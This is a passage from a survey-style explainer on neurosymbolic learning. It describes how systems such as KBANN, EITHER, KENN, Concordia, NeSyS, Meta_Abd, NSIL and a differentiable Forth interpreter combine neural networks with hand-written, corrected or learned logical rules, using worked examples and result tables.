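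Bizzaro and Daniele agree that inductive logic programming could in principle cover everything from no knowledge to full knowledge. Their complaint is that current differentiable systems don't. They found none that could directly carry out an instruction such as "keep some subset of these rules", so they modified a public version of ∂ILP in four ways:

- They added a filter that limits each predicate to its own candidate rules.
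- They added helper predicates to join several formulas with AND.
- They computed the truth value of each candidate rule separately with product logic, because the rules themselves did not fit ∂ILP's templates.
- They made the system train on small batches of examples.

The modified system could then choose among the same candidate rules as their own method. This shows that the existing tools are inconvenient, not that they can't do the job. Bizzaro and Daniele were also promoting an alternative, which covers only propositional logic, whereas inductive logic programming can learn recursive rules about arbitrary objects.

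Symbolic rule learners are more flexible about what they accept, but a network can't learn its concepts through them by ordinary gradient descent. Rader and Russo's survey includes a card game in which the system sees four cards and has to name the winner. The label gives only the winner, and millions of card combinations can fit it. Three systems trained to recognise the cards from these labels scored 25%, the same as guessing, although two of them had the rules of the game. NeSyGPT scored 100% using a pre-trained image-and-language model, fine-tuned on labelled cards, and a symbolic learner for the rules. There is still no convenient way to supply any part of a formula and train a network through the rest, though this matters only if good concepts aren't available from elsewhere.

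### Do foundation models make this unnecessary?

Foundation models are large neural networks, pre-trained on broad data, that can perform many tasks from a written instruction, or prompt. Stein and colleagues argue that these models should replace the trained concept extractor. In their proposal, a prompted model extracts the concepts from the input and an ordinary program computes the answer from them, with no further training.

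Stein and colleagues compared the best prompted model with the best trained system on five tasks. Training was ahead by 11 percentage points for adding five handwritten digits, 25 for handwritten formulas and 31 for leaves. Prompting was ahead by 39 points for family relationships and 15 for CLEVR. The prompted models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now old. Larger models generally did better, so current ones have probably closed more of the gap. Stein and colleagues also attribute part of the trained systems' lead to memorised quirks of the datasets. Adding a small amount of noise to the images of formulas lowered the trained system's score by 21 points and the prompted model's by only 6.

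This is a strong argument against training a network from scratch to recognise ordinary objects. Stein and colleagues make exceptions for specialised fields with little pre-training data, where they recommend fine-tuning, and for settings that need small models. Marconato and colleagues agree that foundation models may supply good concepts, especially elementary ones such as colour and shape. But they urge caution, citing evidence, including *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), that these models can miss some basic visual concepts.

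The objection weakens the case for learning part of the logic much less, because the proposal still needs a program. On the family texts, the prompted model stayed accurate on longer chains of reasoning with the program and did worse without it. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that relying on hand-written programs greatly limits their approach. They see determining which concepts and which program to use as the main remaining problem.

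Foundation models can write programs too, which would remove the need for an expert. Rader and Russo describe LLM-ARC, in which a language model writes logical rules and tests for them, then revises the rules. It scored 88% on a set of expert-written logic problems, compared with 74% for GPT-4 reasoning in ordinary language. However, LLM-ARC and similar systems write a new program for each question, which is closer to translation than to finding one general rule behind many examples. Rader and Russo say that finding general rules is harder for language models, but their evidence predates the current models, so the difficulty may have shrunk.

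Programs written by a language model can have the same hidden faults as programs written by people. Marconato and colleagues describe research in which models invented both the concepts and the program for a task, and reached high accuracy even though the concepts did not match the input. Good answers are therefore not enough to validate such a program, and a developer may want to keep some of its rules and reject others.

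In LLM2LAS, another system in the survey, a language model does the expert's job of specifying part of the logic by proposing the vocabulary from which rules may be built. A symbolic learner then learns the rest by searching for rules that fit the examples. Rader and Russo consider this promising because it saves manual work and still produces rules that provably fit the data.

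## Correcting, weighting and discarding doubtful rules

A developer who doubts some of the rules for a task can let the data correct them, weight them or discard them. Work on correcting rules is the oldest. Researchers in the 1980s and 1990s called it theory revision or theory refinement, using "theory" to mean a rule base. Two of them, Mooney and Shavlik, review it in *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement* (2021). The corrected rules were meant to be more accurate than both the hand-written rules alone and a learner that had only labelled examples. Mooney and Shavlik concede that this work never had the lasting impact of some other research from that time.

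### Rules as the starting weights of a network

Towell and Shavlik (1994), in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*, describe KBANN, which translates propositional rules into a neural network and then trains the network on examples. Each conclusion becomes a neuron, and each condition becomes an input to it. A condition that must be true gets a weight of ω, and a negated condition gets −ω. The neuron also has a bias θ, which the weighted inputs have to exceed. It depends on *P*, the number of conditions that are not negated:

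$$\theta = \left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)\omega \qquad \text{output} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\left(\sum_i w_i x_i - \theta\right)}}$$

Towell and Shavlik usually set ω to 4. In the engineer's draft rule for the garden controller, "warn if it is raining and the pump is running", each condition gets a weight of 4, and the bias is 1.5 × 4 = 6. If both conditions are true, the total is 8 − 6 = 2 and the output is 0.88. If only one is true, the total is 4 − 6 = −2 and the output is 0.12. The untrained network therefore gives the same answers as the rule.

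KBANN also connects the neuron to inputs that the rule doesn't mention, such as "the sprinkler is on", with weights close to zero. The right rule in this example is "warn if it is raining and the sprinkler is on". Training can reach it by raising the sprinkler's weight to about 4 and lowering the pump's to about 0, without anyone specifying in advance which part of the draft is wrong. A user who suspects that whole rules are missing can add spare neurons.

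Such a network is hard to correct because its initial outputs are close to 0 or 1. When it is raining with the sprinkler on and the pump off, the draft gives 0.12, but the right answer is 1. The slope of the squared error, then the standard loss, with respect to the neuron's total is only −0.09. Cross-entropy, which uses logarithms of the output, gives a slope of −0.88, so Towell and Shavlik trained with that instead.

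### Recognising promoters in DNA

Their best-known test was recognising promoters, short DNA sequences that precede genes. The dataset has 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long. A colleague derived 14 rules from the biological literature. The rules require, among other things, particular patterns of letters about 35 and 10 positions before the start of the gene. These patterns are so strict that the rules recognise none of the 53 promoters, so they do no better than guessing on this dataset.

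The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* page lists the errors of several methods. Each learning system classified every sequence after training on the other 105.

| Method | What it used | Errors out of 106 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | Rules and examples | 4 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary neural network | Examples | 8 | 7.5% |
| O'Neill's filters | A biologist's analysis | 12 | 11.3% |
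| Nearest neighbour | Examples | 13 | 12.3% |
| ID3 (decision tree) | Examples | 19 | 17.9% |

KBANN made half as many errors as the ordinary network, but the difference was only four sequences. The 1994 paper's version of this comparison also used a lenient count, with a sequence counted as an error only if it was misclassified in most of eleven trials. With simple averages and 80 training examples, KBANN's error rate was 7.5%, about four percentage points below the ordinary network's.

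The rules made more difference with small training sets, where KBANN's error rate was about 20 points lower than the ordinary network's. KBANN needed about 15 examples to come within five points of its final error rate, while the ordinary network needed more than 50. On a second DNA task, with 23 rules and over 3,000 examples, KBANN had a similar advantage when examples were few, but its final error rate was two points higher than the ordinary network's. Towell and Shavlik suggest that these rules were too sparse to help much and may have kept the network from finding a very different solution.

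They also tested what the promoter rules contributed. A network with KBANN's connections but random starting weights did no better than an ordinary one. An ordinary network did improve when it was first connected only to the letters that the rules mention and then given some of the missing connections, but even the best version was significantly worse than KBANN. KBANN's advantage seems to have come from combining the structure of the rules with their weights.

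Damaging the rules on purpose gave a rough idea of how wrong they could be before KBANN lost its advantage over an ordinary network. KBANN did worse than the ordinary network once about 30% of the conditions had been inverted (from "must be true" to "must be false", or the reverse). Irrelevant extra conditions did much less harm. KBANN was still ahead with one added for every two original conditions, and also when up to 10% of its rules were removed. Towell and Shavlik advise experts to include any rule that might be useful, but add that "it is better to say nothing than something that is absolutely false".

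Adding random rules also had little effect, but this was a weak test. The added rules had four conditions on average, so each would match only about one sequence in 256. A plausible false rule that applied to many sequences could do far more damage.

### Getting the corrected rules back out

Training changes the weights, so producing corrected rules that a person can read takes a further step. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, group each neuron's inputs by weight, replace the weights in each group with their average, and remove groups that never affect the outcome. Suppose that after training the garden network has weights of 4.1 for rain, 3.9 for the sprinkler and 0.2 for the pump, and a bias of 6. Rain and the sprinkler form a group with a weight of 4. The method drops the pump because its 0.2 can never change whether the total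 exceeds 6. The remaining rule, "warn if at least two of these two conditions hold", is correct.

Rules of the form "at least *M* of these *N* conditions" are compact, while a more direct method, which searches for combinations of inputs that exceed the bias, produced about 300 rules for each DNA task. Towell and Shavlik report that these shorter rules were nearly as accurate as the networks, and at least as accurate as rules from systems that edit rules directly. The names of the rules remain valid only if each neuron keeps its meaning during training. This was usually true in the networks they examined, but the training does not enforce it.

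### Editing rules without a network

EITHER and FORTE keep the rules in symbolic form throughout. EITHER, which handles propositional rules, separates the training examples the rules classify correctly from those they misclassify, and traces each failure to a part of the rule base. The decision-tree learner ID3 then looks for a change that corrects the failures without causing errors on the other examples. FORTE revises first-order rules. It tries a range of revisions, makes the best one and repeats this until no revision improves the rules. Mooney and Shavlik mention that FORTE could also debug simple programs by students learning logic programming.

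These systems add or delete conditions and clauses. If all eight situations in the garden example are equally common, the draft "rain and pump" is right in six of them. Deleting "pump" first gives "rain", which is also right in six, so a search that evaluates one edit at a time would gain nothing from this deletion. Adding "sprinkler" first gives "rain and sprinkler and pump", which is right in seven, and deleting "pump" then gives the right rule. A search that accepts only improvements can therefore succeed here, but it could get stuck on a rule base that needs two changes at once.

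When EITHER deletes a condition from a rule, the condition is removed completely, and an expert can check the new rule immediately. But EITHER was less accurate than KBANN on promoters, by at least five percentage points at every training size that Towell and Shavlik compared. FOCL, a related first-order system, had an error rate of 14.2% with 80 examples, against KBANN's 7.5%. Part of KBANN's lead came from its underlying learner, since ordinary neural networks also beat ID3, the learner EITHER uses, on this data. However, KBANN also reduced its learner's error rate by a larger proportion than EITHER reduced ID3's.

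Another system from this period, RAPTURE, used both approaches. It gave rules numerical certainty factors, adjusted these by gradient descent, and changed the rules themselves only if that wasn't enough.

### A learnable weight on each rule

Many later systems leave the wording of the rules alone and learn how much each one should count. Alessandro Daniele and Luciano Serafini's Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks (KENN) add a layer that adjusts a network's predictions to fit a set of clauses. For each clause, the layer raises the score *z* of every literal by

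$$\delta_i = w\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where *w* is the clause's learned weight and *z* is the network's raw score, before conversion to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a network outputs 0.9 for "the sprinkler is on" and 0.25 for "the pump is running", and the clause requires the pump to run whenever the sprinkler is on. The clause can be satisfied by turning the sprinkler off or the pump on. The pump is closer to satisfying it, so it gets three quarters of the adjustment. With *w* = 2, the pump's output rises to 0.60 and the sprinkler's falls to 0.85. With *w* = 0.1, the outputs hardly change, and with *w* = 0 the clause has no effect.

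Logical Neural Networks, from IBM Research, put weights on the conditions inside a rule. Their AND is a weighted form of the Łukasiewicz operator:

$$\text{AND}(x) = \max\Bigl(0,\ \min\bigl(1,\ \beta - \textstyle\sum_i w_i(1 - x_i)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

A low weight reduces a condition's effect on the output, as in the soft AND neurons of Wang and colleagues. With β = 1, lowering the pump's weight in the draft rule from 1 to 0.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.9 when it is raining and the pump is off. Learning can add a condition only if someone listed it as a possible input.

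Feldstein, Jurčius and Tsamoura (2023), in *Parallel Neurosymbolic Integration with Concordia*, go further and suggest using weights to learn which rules belong in the rule base. A developer could supply many formulas, and training would push the weights of the useless ones to zero. In their system, Concordia, a neural network and a set of weighted rules each predict the answer, and the neural network learns from both the labels and the rules' predictions. A gating network determines how much each prediction counts for a given input. If the neural network's prediction counts for 70% and the rules' for 30%, and they assign 0.9 and 0.4 to an answer, the result is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

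They tried this with a large set of rules for entity linking in biomedical text, which means matching names to the things they refer to. Many of the rules did not contribute to the task. With every weight set to 1, the rules alone were 74.7% accurate. Learning the weights raised this only to 75.2%, so either the useless rules had done little harm or the learned weights did little to reduce it. BERT, a pre-trained language model, scored 88.5% after training on the labelled half of the data. Concordia, which combined BERT with the rules and also used the unlabelled half, scored 91.4%. These results support using the rules, but they are weak evidence that the weights identified the useless ones.

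Learned weights can also give experts feedback on their assumptions. In *Neural-Symbolic Knowledge Tracing*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts whether a student will answer the next maths question correctly. They gave it rules about signs that the student has or hasn't mastered the material. With only 10% of the training data, the model ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one more than 80% of the time. After training, repeated wrong answers influenced its predictions more than signs of mastery did. A teacher might find that useful, but it doesn't show that the rules about mastery are false.

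### Why a small weight is not a rejection

The effects of a rule with a small weight can add up, as can those of the irrelevant clauses that never quite disappear from ∂ILP. In a log-linear model such as a Markov logic network, a rule about pairs of people has 10,000 ground instances when there are 100 people. If the rule has a weight of 0.02 and one situation breaks 200 more of these instances than another, that situation is e⁴, or about 55, times less likely, other things being equal. Towell and Shavlik met a similar problem in KBANN, where extracted rules differed from the network mainly because they left out many low-weight links.

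Setting every rule weight below a threshold to zero removes those rules, but like other forms of discretisation, it can change the model's answers. The choice operator in Bizzaro and Daniele's Logic of Hypotheses avoids this by making the selection of a definite formula part of learning.

It is also hard to tell why a weight is small. Two copies of a rule with weights of 1 have the same effect as one copy with a weight of 2, so a true rule can have a low weight because another rule supplies some of the same effect. If a rule's conditions never occur in the training data, its weight may stay at its initial value, so a false rule could keep a high initial weight until its conditions first occur.

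Weighting can discard a rule that needs only a small correction. Suppose an engineer supplies the rule "warn if it is raining" but omits a condition about the sprinkler. If the sprinkler is on in half of all rainy situations, the rule is right half the time it applies. In a log-linear model with only this rule, the best weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0, so training gives the rule no effect. EITHER could have added the missing condition and made the rule correct.

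### Rules written by a language model and filtered on data

Language models can now supply large numbers of candidate rules, which makes it more important to separate good rules from bad ones. *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this for world models, which predict what happens after an action. It uses three text-based environments: elementary science tasks (ScienceWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and crafting in Minecraft (PlanCraft). The paper's system, NeSyS, combines a small language model with rules written as Python functions. A rule gives each possible outcome a score between −1 and 1, or 0 if the rule does not apply.

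The rules come from the small model's mistakes:

1. The small model answers a set of development questions, and the system groups its errors by similarity.
2. A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, writes a rule for each group.
3. The system keeps the rule only if it raises accuracy on the development questions. Otherwise GPT-5-mini can revise it up to three times.
4. The small model trains on the available examples, with fewer of those that the rules already cover.
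5. The system drops rules that now hurt the improved model, and GPT-5-mini writes new ones for the remaining errors.

After the first round of rules and again at the end, the system adjusts a weight for each rule. To answer a question, it multiplies the small model's probability *pᵢ* for each outcome by a factor that depends on the weighted sum *Eᵢ* of the rule scores:

$$\tilde{p}_i = p_i\, e^{\gamma E_i} \qquad \gamma = 1 + \max_k \log p_k - \min_k \log p_k$$

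Suppose the model gives a wrong outcome 0.9 and the right one 0.1, and a rule with a weight of 1 scores the wrong outcome −1. Then γ is 3.2, and the wrong outcome drops to 0.04, below the right one. With γ fixed at 1, the wrong outcome would drop only to 0.33 and would still win. The formula makes a full-strength penalty large enough to override the model's prediction, however confident the model is. A rule with a weight of 0.2 would leave the wrong outcome at 0.47, so it could change the result only when the two outcomes were closer.

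The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice test questions. The combined system trained its language model on 35% to 60% of the examples.

| Environment | Language model | Model trained on all examples | Final rules alone | Combined system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 64.4% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| | Qwen, 4 billion | 68.3% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| WebShop | Llama, 1 billion | 47.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
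| | Qwen, 4 billion | 47.3% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| PlanCraft | Llama, 1 billion | 80.5% | 81.2% | 87.7% |
| | Qwen, 4 billion | 90.1% | 77.0% | 88.4% |

The combination beat full training in five of the six cases. In WebShop, nearly all of the gain came from the rules. The second round of rule writing also helped there. On questions about the layout of product pages, the first rules for Qwen were 23.5% accurate, and the final ones were 100% accurate. The trained model made different mistakes from the untrained one, and these helped GPT-5-mini write better rules.

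When Zhao and colleagues fixed γ at 1, average accuracy across the environments fell from 82.7% to 70.1% for Llama and from 83.7% to 73.9% for Qwen. Combining the scores with a weighted average worked about as well as the original method. Learned rule weights improved accuracy on the development questions by only 2.6 points on average over equal weights, so the weighting mattered much less than giving the rules enough force.

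The choice of model to write the rules mattered more in WebShop than in PlanCraft. In PlanCraft, accuracy was 87.1% when Qwen wrote its own rules and 87.4% when GPT-5-mini wrote them under the same settings. In WebShop, only six of Qwen's rules passed the filter, compared with 30 of GPT-5-mini's, and accuracy was 80.3% with Qwen's rules and 92.6% with GPT-5-mini's. People also contributed some of the logic, because the prompts included example rules. One was that clicking "buy now" fails if the page has no such button.

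The system tests only whether a rule improves the combined answers, so a flawed rule can pass the filter if others make up for its errors. On the development questions, 19 of the 216 final rules scored a wrong outcome higher, on average, than the right one. One PlanCraft rule mildly rewards any change in the crafting output, even an irrelevant one, and relies on other rules to penalise the bad cases. A developer who copied this rule into another system could get worse results.

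The system also used the same development questions to find errors, accept rules and set weights, so some rules may fit quirks of those questions. The test questions were separate, so the accuracy figures are more trustworthy than the individual rules. In the only open-ended test, a shopping agent's average reward rose from 0.276 to 0.328 over 100 sessions when it received advice from the world model and its rules.

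Two systems from 2025 use learned rules differently. WALL-E 2.0 also turns rules into executable functions, but it reports their results as text to a language model, which may not act on them. When Zhao and colleagues built a version of this approach for their small models, it averaged 49.0% with Llama and 56.5% with Qwen. They note that the original WALL-E work used much larger models, which follow instructions better. PSALM infers what each action requires and changes, and passes these rules to a symbolic planner, falling back on a language model if planning fails. A false rule is more serious in such a system, because the planner relies on it directly, with no model probability to weigh against it.

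### What each method can repair

The methods differ most in what they can do about missing knowledge. In the table, a missing concept is one that the rules need but have no symbol for, such as "the soil is already wet" in the garden example.

| Method | False rule | Missing condition | Missing rule | Missing concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBANN | Its weights can shrink | A link with a weight near zero can grow | Needs spare neurons | A spare neuron can combine existing inputs, without a name |
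| EITHER and FORTE | Can delete it | Can add one | Can learn one | Cannot add new input features |
| KENN and Concordia | Its weight can shrink | Needs a corrected version among the supplied rules | Needs the rule among those supplied | Cannot add one |
| Logical Neural Networks | The weights of its conditions can shrink | Needs the condition among the listed inputs | Needs the rule among those supplied | Cannot add one |
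| NeSyS | Drops it if it lowers development accuracy | The language model can rewrite the rule | The language model can write one | New code can compute one from the text |

NeSyS has the widest range because a Python function can check anything in the text, including features nobody listed in advance. But it can't recover information the text doesn't contain. If the garden controller has no data on the soil, no method in the table can learn a correct rule about wet soil.

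All of these repairs also depend on examples that expose the fault. EITHER can't correct "rain and pump" if the sprinkler and the pump are always on together in the training data, because the draft then gives the right answer every time. The DNA and text experiments had the further advantage that their inputs were already symbols. If a network has to recognise the sprinkler and the pump in photographs, a wrong warning could come from a misread image instead of a bad rule.

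## Adding missing rules and filling gaps in given ones

Some rule bases are correct but incomplete. A learner can then keep the given rules fixed and search only for what is missing, whether that is a whole rule or one step in the middle of a program. This makes the search smaller than it would be if every rule might be wrong, but the learner can't recover if a given rule is false.

### Background knowledge and the search for rules

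Inductive logic programming treats the given part as background knowledge *B*, a set of facts and rules that the learner takes as true. The learner looks for additional rules *H* that, together with *B*, entail every positive example and no negative one:

$$B \cup H \models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{+} \qquad B \cup H \not\models e \ \text{ for every } e \in E^{-}$$

Take a family in which Tom is the father of Ann, Ann is the mother of Eve, Sue is the mother of Max, and Max is the father of Leo. *B* contains these four facts and two rules, namely that fathers are parents and that mothers are parents. The positive examples are that Tom is a grandparent of Eve and Sue is a grandparent of Leo. The negative example is that Tom is a grandparent of Ann. One new rule is enough:

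$$\text{grandparent}(X,Y) \leftarrow \text{parent}(X,Z),\ \text{parent}(Z,Y)$$

Without the two rules about parents, the learner would need separate rules for a mother's father and a father's mother. It would also have no basis for adding a rule for a father's father, because no example shows one. The given rules make the learned program shorter and extend it to cases missing from the data.

The user has to limit the search, often with mode declarations. These list the relations that may appear in a rule's conclusion and in its conditions, and the type of each slot. Here they might allow "father", "mother" and "parent" as conditions, with at most two conditions per rule and one extra variable, Z. Each relation can hold between six ordered pairs of different variables, so there are 18 possible conditions. These form up to 171 rules, 18 with one condition and 153 with two. Most are useless,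 such as "X is a grandparent of Y if Y is the mother of X".

A metarule is a stricter limit. It is a rule template that fixes where the variables go and leaves only the relations open:

$$P(X,Y) \leftarrow Q(X,Z),\ R(Z,Y)$$

Logicians call this a second-order rule because P, Q and R stand for relations instead of objects. With "grandparent" as P and three relations to choose from for Q and R, the metarule leaves 3 × 3 = 9 rules. With ten relations, it would leave 100 rules, while the mode declarations would leave 1,830. A program is a set of rules, so each additional candidate rule doubles the number of possible programs.

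Meta-interpretive learning, the approach that uses metarules, builds rules while trying to prove the examples. To prove that Tom is a grandparent of Eve, it must find a Z for which Q(Tom, Z) and R(Z, Eve) hold. Ann works as Z if Q is "father" and R is "mother". But that rule doesn't cover Sue and Leo, so the learner must either add another rule or go back and use "parent" for both Q and R. A learner that prefers short programs will use "parent". If the target were "great-grandparent" and nobody had supplied "grandparent", this metarule would work only if the learner invented "grandparent" as a helper. Each invented relation can also fill Q and R, which enlarges the search again.

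ILASP and FastLAS, two rule learners for answer set programming, can tolerate errors in the examples. Each example *e* has a weight *W(e)*, and the learner minimises the length of the program, counted in literals, plus the weights of the examples it gets wrong:

$$\text{score}(H) = |H| + \sum_{e \text{ not covered by } H} W(e)$$

The grandparent rule has three literals. If it failed on one example with a weight of 2, its score would be 5. Adding another three-literal rule to cover that example would raise the score to 6, so the learner would treat the example as an error. If the example had a weight of 10, the learner would add the rule.

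The weights are a simple way to connect a rule learner to a neural network. Cunnington, Russo and colleagues (2021), in *NSL*, used a pre-trained digit classifier and weighted each example by the classifier's lowest confidence in any of the example's images. FastLAS then learned what makes a Sudoku grid invalid, even when some of the digit images were rotated by 90 degrees. An ordinary neural network needed 12.5 times as many examples to do as well. But someone had to supply both the trained classifier and the limits on the rules.

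### When the input is images

*Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (Dai and Muggleton, 2020) removed the need for a trained classifier. Its system, Meta_Abd, learns the missing rules while learning to read the images. For images with the label *y*, it looks for a reading *z* and a program *H* that, together with the background knowledge *B*, entail *y*.

In the main experiment, each example was a sequence of two to five handwritten digits, labelled with their sum or their product. Dai and Muggleton supplied metarules, basic list operations and three predicates. "Add" replaces the first two numbers in a list with their sum, "mult" replaces them with their product, and "eq" returns the number that is left at the end. The system had to find out which operation to use and that it should repeat it. For sums it learned this program:

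$$f(A,B) \leftarrow \text{eq}(A,B)$$
$$f(A,B) \leftarrow \text{add}(A,C),\ f(C,B)$$

Given the list 1, 2, 3, the program adds the first two numbers to get 3, 3, adds again to get 6, and returns 6. Training repeats four steps:

1. The system uses the metarules to build a candidate program from the given predicates.
2. It turns the program into equations about the unknown digits, and a constraint solver finds readings that satisfy them.
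3. It scores each combination of program and reading.
4. It trains the network on the readings from the best combination, as if they were correct labels.

The score multiplies a preference for short programs by the network's probability for the reading, where *c(H)* is the size of the program:

$$\text{score}(H,z) = \frac{6}{(\pi\, c(H))^2}\; p(z \mid x)$$

A program twice as long therefore needs readings that are four times as probable to get the same score.

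An error in either the image readings or the program can cause an error in the other. If the images show 1, 2 and 3 and the label is 6, both the sum and the product fit the label, and only other examples can show which is right. If the untrained network reads the images as 2, 2 and 3, a program that multiplies the last two digits also fits.

In *Neuro-Symbolic Learning of Answer Set Programs from Raw Data* (2022), Cunnington, Law and colleagues later ran their own system, the Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Learner (NSIL), on the same task. The table shows the results for sums after training on 3,000 sequences. It includes the LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences, both with and without a built-in module for addition.

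| System | Accuracy on single digits | Average error, 5 digits | 10 digits | 100 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 9.8% | 15.3 | 44.3 | 449.8 |
| LSTM with addition module | 7.0% | 6.1 | 29.9 | 435.4 |
| Meta_Abd | 95.3% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 6.6 |
| Meta_Abd, one labelled image per digit | 98.1% | 0.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| NSIL | 98.4% | 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.0 |

The digits in a sequence of 100 add up to about 450 on average, so the LSTM did about as well as a model that always outputs 0. Meta_Abd's remaining errors come from misread digits, since the program it learned is correct for any length. DeepProbLog did not beat Meta_Abd, even though Dai and Muggleton gave it the complete program. It had not finished training on sums after 72 hours, and on products its accuracy on single digits was 93.6%, compared with 97.7% for Meta_Abd.

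Meta_Abd sometimes got stuck in a wrong solution. This happened more often with sums than with products, because more digit readings fit a typical sum. Training the network first on one labelled image of each digit reduced the problem, even though the network was only 20% to 35% accurate after this step.

In another experiment, the system had to rank images of digits by size. It first learned what "sorted" means from fewer than 20 lists that were in order, using a network that compared two images. Nobody told it whether to look for "greater than" or "less than". It then learned to try different orders until one was sorted. For lists of five images, 91.8% of its rankings were entirely correct, against 88.3% for NeuralSort, a neural method with a sorting operation built in. For seven images, the figures were 87.4% and 80.5%. Trying different orders is very slow because seven images have 5,040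 possible orders, but Dai and Muggleton chose this method to match the knowledge that NeuralSort had.

In Meta_Abd, each additional digit multiplies the number of possible readings by ten, and the number of programs grows with the number of predicates and metarules and with program length.

### How NSIL corrects its own rules

Meta_Abd trains the network on one reading of each example, and that reading may be wrong. NSIL trains it on all the readings that the current rules allow, weighted by probability, as DeepProbLog does. NSIL uses ILASP or FastLAS to learn the rules, so it can also learn exceptions and constraints, which Meta_Abd can't.

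NSIL starts with a rule that could produce every label in the data, before the network has learned to recognise anything. Rader and Russo explain that this works well for adding two digits because the labels alone can identify the rule. If the available operations are addition, subtraction and multiplication, a label of 13 rules out subtraction, because two digits never differ by more than 9, and multiplication, because no two digits have a product of 13.

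On harder tasks the first rule may be wrong, so NSIL alternates between training the network and learning new rules from weighted examples. In a case from Cunnington and colleagues, a wrong rule gives the label 3 for the pairs "0 and 4", "1 and 2" and "2 and 3", and the system misses 95% of the examples labelled 3. But whenever the label is 3, the network reads the images as 1 and 2, with 75% confidence. NSIL divides the 95 equally among the three pairs, so "0 and 4 should not give 3" and "2 and 3 should not give 3" each get a weight of 31.7. The network's confidence gives "1 and 2 should give 3" a weight of 75 and cancels the weight against that pair. The next round of rule learning therefore favours a rule that keeps "1 and 2" and drops the other two pairs.

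Having to learn the rule for digit addition lowered accuracy only when data were scarce. With all 24,000 training pairs, NSIL, which learned the rule, and NeurASP, which was given it, both reached 97.6% accuracy. With 1,200 pairs, NSIL reached 87.8% and NeurASP 91.5%.

The other arithmetic task was less familiar. If the first digit is even, the answer is the second digit, and otherwise it is the second digit plus 9. NSIL learned exactly these two rules, and with 1,200 pairs its accuracy was 95.1%, about the same as with given rules. It had a lot of help, though. The researchers supplied "even", "not even" and "plus nine" as ready-made relations, along with equality and addition. They then added relations that the answer doesn't need, to see how the search would cope:

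| Relations supplied | Time to find the correct rules |
|---|---|
| Addition, equality, "even", "not even", "plus nine" | 8 minutes |
| The same, with subtraction, multiplication and division | 9 minutes |
| The original five, with "plus one" to "plus eight" | 15 minutes |
| All of them | 16 hours |

NSIL found the right rules every time, but it took about 120 times as long with the full set of relations as with the original five. Each of the two groups of extra relations had added only a few minutes on its own. A user who is unsure which relations the rules need therefore can't simply supply all of them.

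Cunnington and colleagues also tried a problem with no known fast general solution. Each example is a collection of small sets, and the question is whether at most two elements can be chosen so that every set contains at least one of them. NSIL was given images of the elements and a yes-or-no label. It reached 99.6% accuracy, and its rules could also list the solutions, although the labels never included one. The supplied knowledge included the two-element limit, the structure of the collection and a relation for the chosen elements.

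Later work has mostly tried to shrink the search. NeuralFastLAS (2023) first finds a set of rules guaranteed to contain the best solution, then trains the network once. According to Rader and Russo, it solved the even-or-odd task in 18 seconds, compared with 14 minutes for NSIL. On adding three digits, it reached 93%, while NSIL reached 8%. But it can't learn recursive rules, such as the program for adding a list of any length. A 2025 extension of Meta_Abd uses pre-training to narrow its search.

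In an updated version of LLM2LAS, which answers questions about short stories, a language model writes the mode declarations for ILASP. The system solved 15 of 20 question types, and two more with additional background knowledge. For the other three, the set of possible rules was still too large for ILASP to find a solution.

### Gaps inside a program

A sketch, or program with gaps, is useful when a programmer knows a program's structure but not what should happen at one step. *Programming with a Differentiable Forth Interpreter* (Bošnjak, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2017) lets the programmer leave such steps as slots, which neural networks fill. Forth programs work on a stack, a pile of values, and their commands mostly use the values at the top.

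Their sorting sketches follow bubble sort, which goes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbouring numbers that are in the wrong order. In the "Compare" sketch, the network receives two numbers and chooses whether to swap them. In the less detailed "Permute" sketch, it receives the same two numbers but must choose among the six possible orders of three values, one of them from a second stack. Digits from 0 to 9 form 100 pairs, so the slot the network fills has 2^100 possible behaviours in Compare (100 bits) and 6^100 in Permute (258 bits). The programmer supplies everything else, including the loops.

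To train the slots by gradient descent, Bošnjak and colleagues made the whole Forth machine differentiable. Its state *S* consists of the stacks, the memory and a program counter, which records the command to run next. During training the counter can be spread over several commands. The machine runs all of them and averages the resulting states, weighted by the counter's values *c*:

$$S_{n+1} = \sum_i c_i\, w_i(S_n)$$

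Here *wᵢ* is the effect of command *i*. A slot can blend its options in the same way. If the top two values are 5 and 3 and the network gives swapping a weight of 0.8, the top position holds 3 with weight 0.8 and 5 with weight 0.2.

In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve and colleagues repeated the sorting experiment with a network that decides whether to swap. The table shows the share of positions the trained systems got right when sorting 64 numbers.

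| System | Trained on lists of 2 | Lists of 3 | Lists of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequence network | 13.3% | 13.6% | 15.9% |
| Forth, Permute sketch | 100% | 100% | 7.8% |
| Forth, Compare sketch | 100% | 100% | 20.7% |
| DeepProbLog | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Both Forth sketches learned to sort lists of any length from very short examples. They failed when the training lists had four numbers, though the more detailed sketch failed less badly. Longer lists made learning harder because bubble sort takes 120 machine steps on four numbers, and the gradients became unstable over that many steps. DeepProbLog still sorted perfectly after training on lists of six, probably because it considers the swap and no-swap cases separately instead of averaging machine states. It also learned faster. When trained on lists of three, it learned to sort perfectly in 14 seconds, while the Forth system took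 160 seconds on a graphics processor.

The inputs in these experiments were clean numbers. Dai and Muggleton instead gave DeepProbLog images of digits and a complete sorting program in which a network determined each swap, but DeepProbLog never finished.
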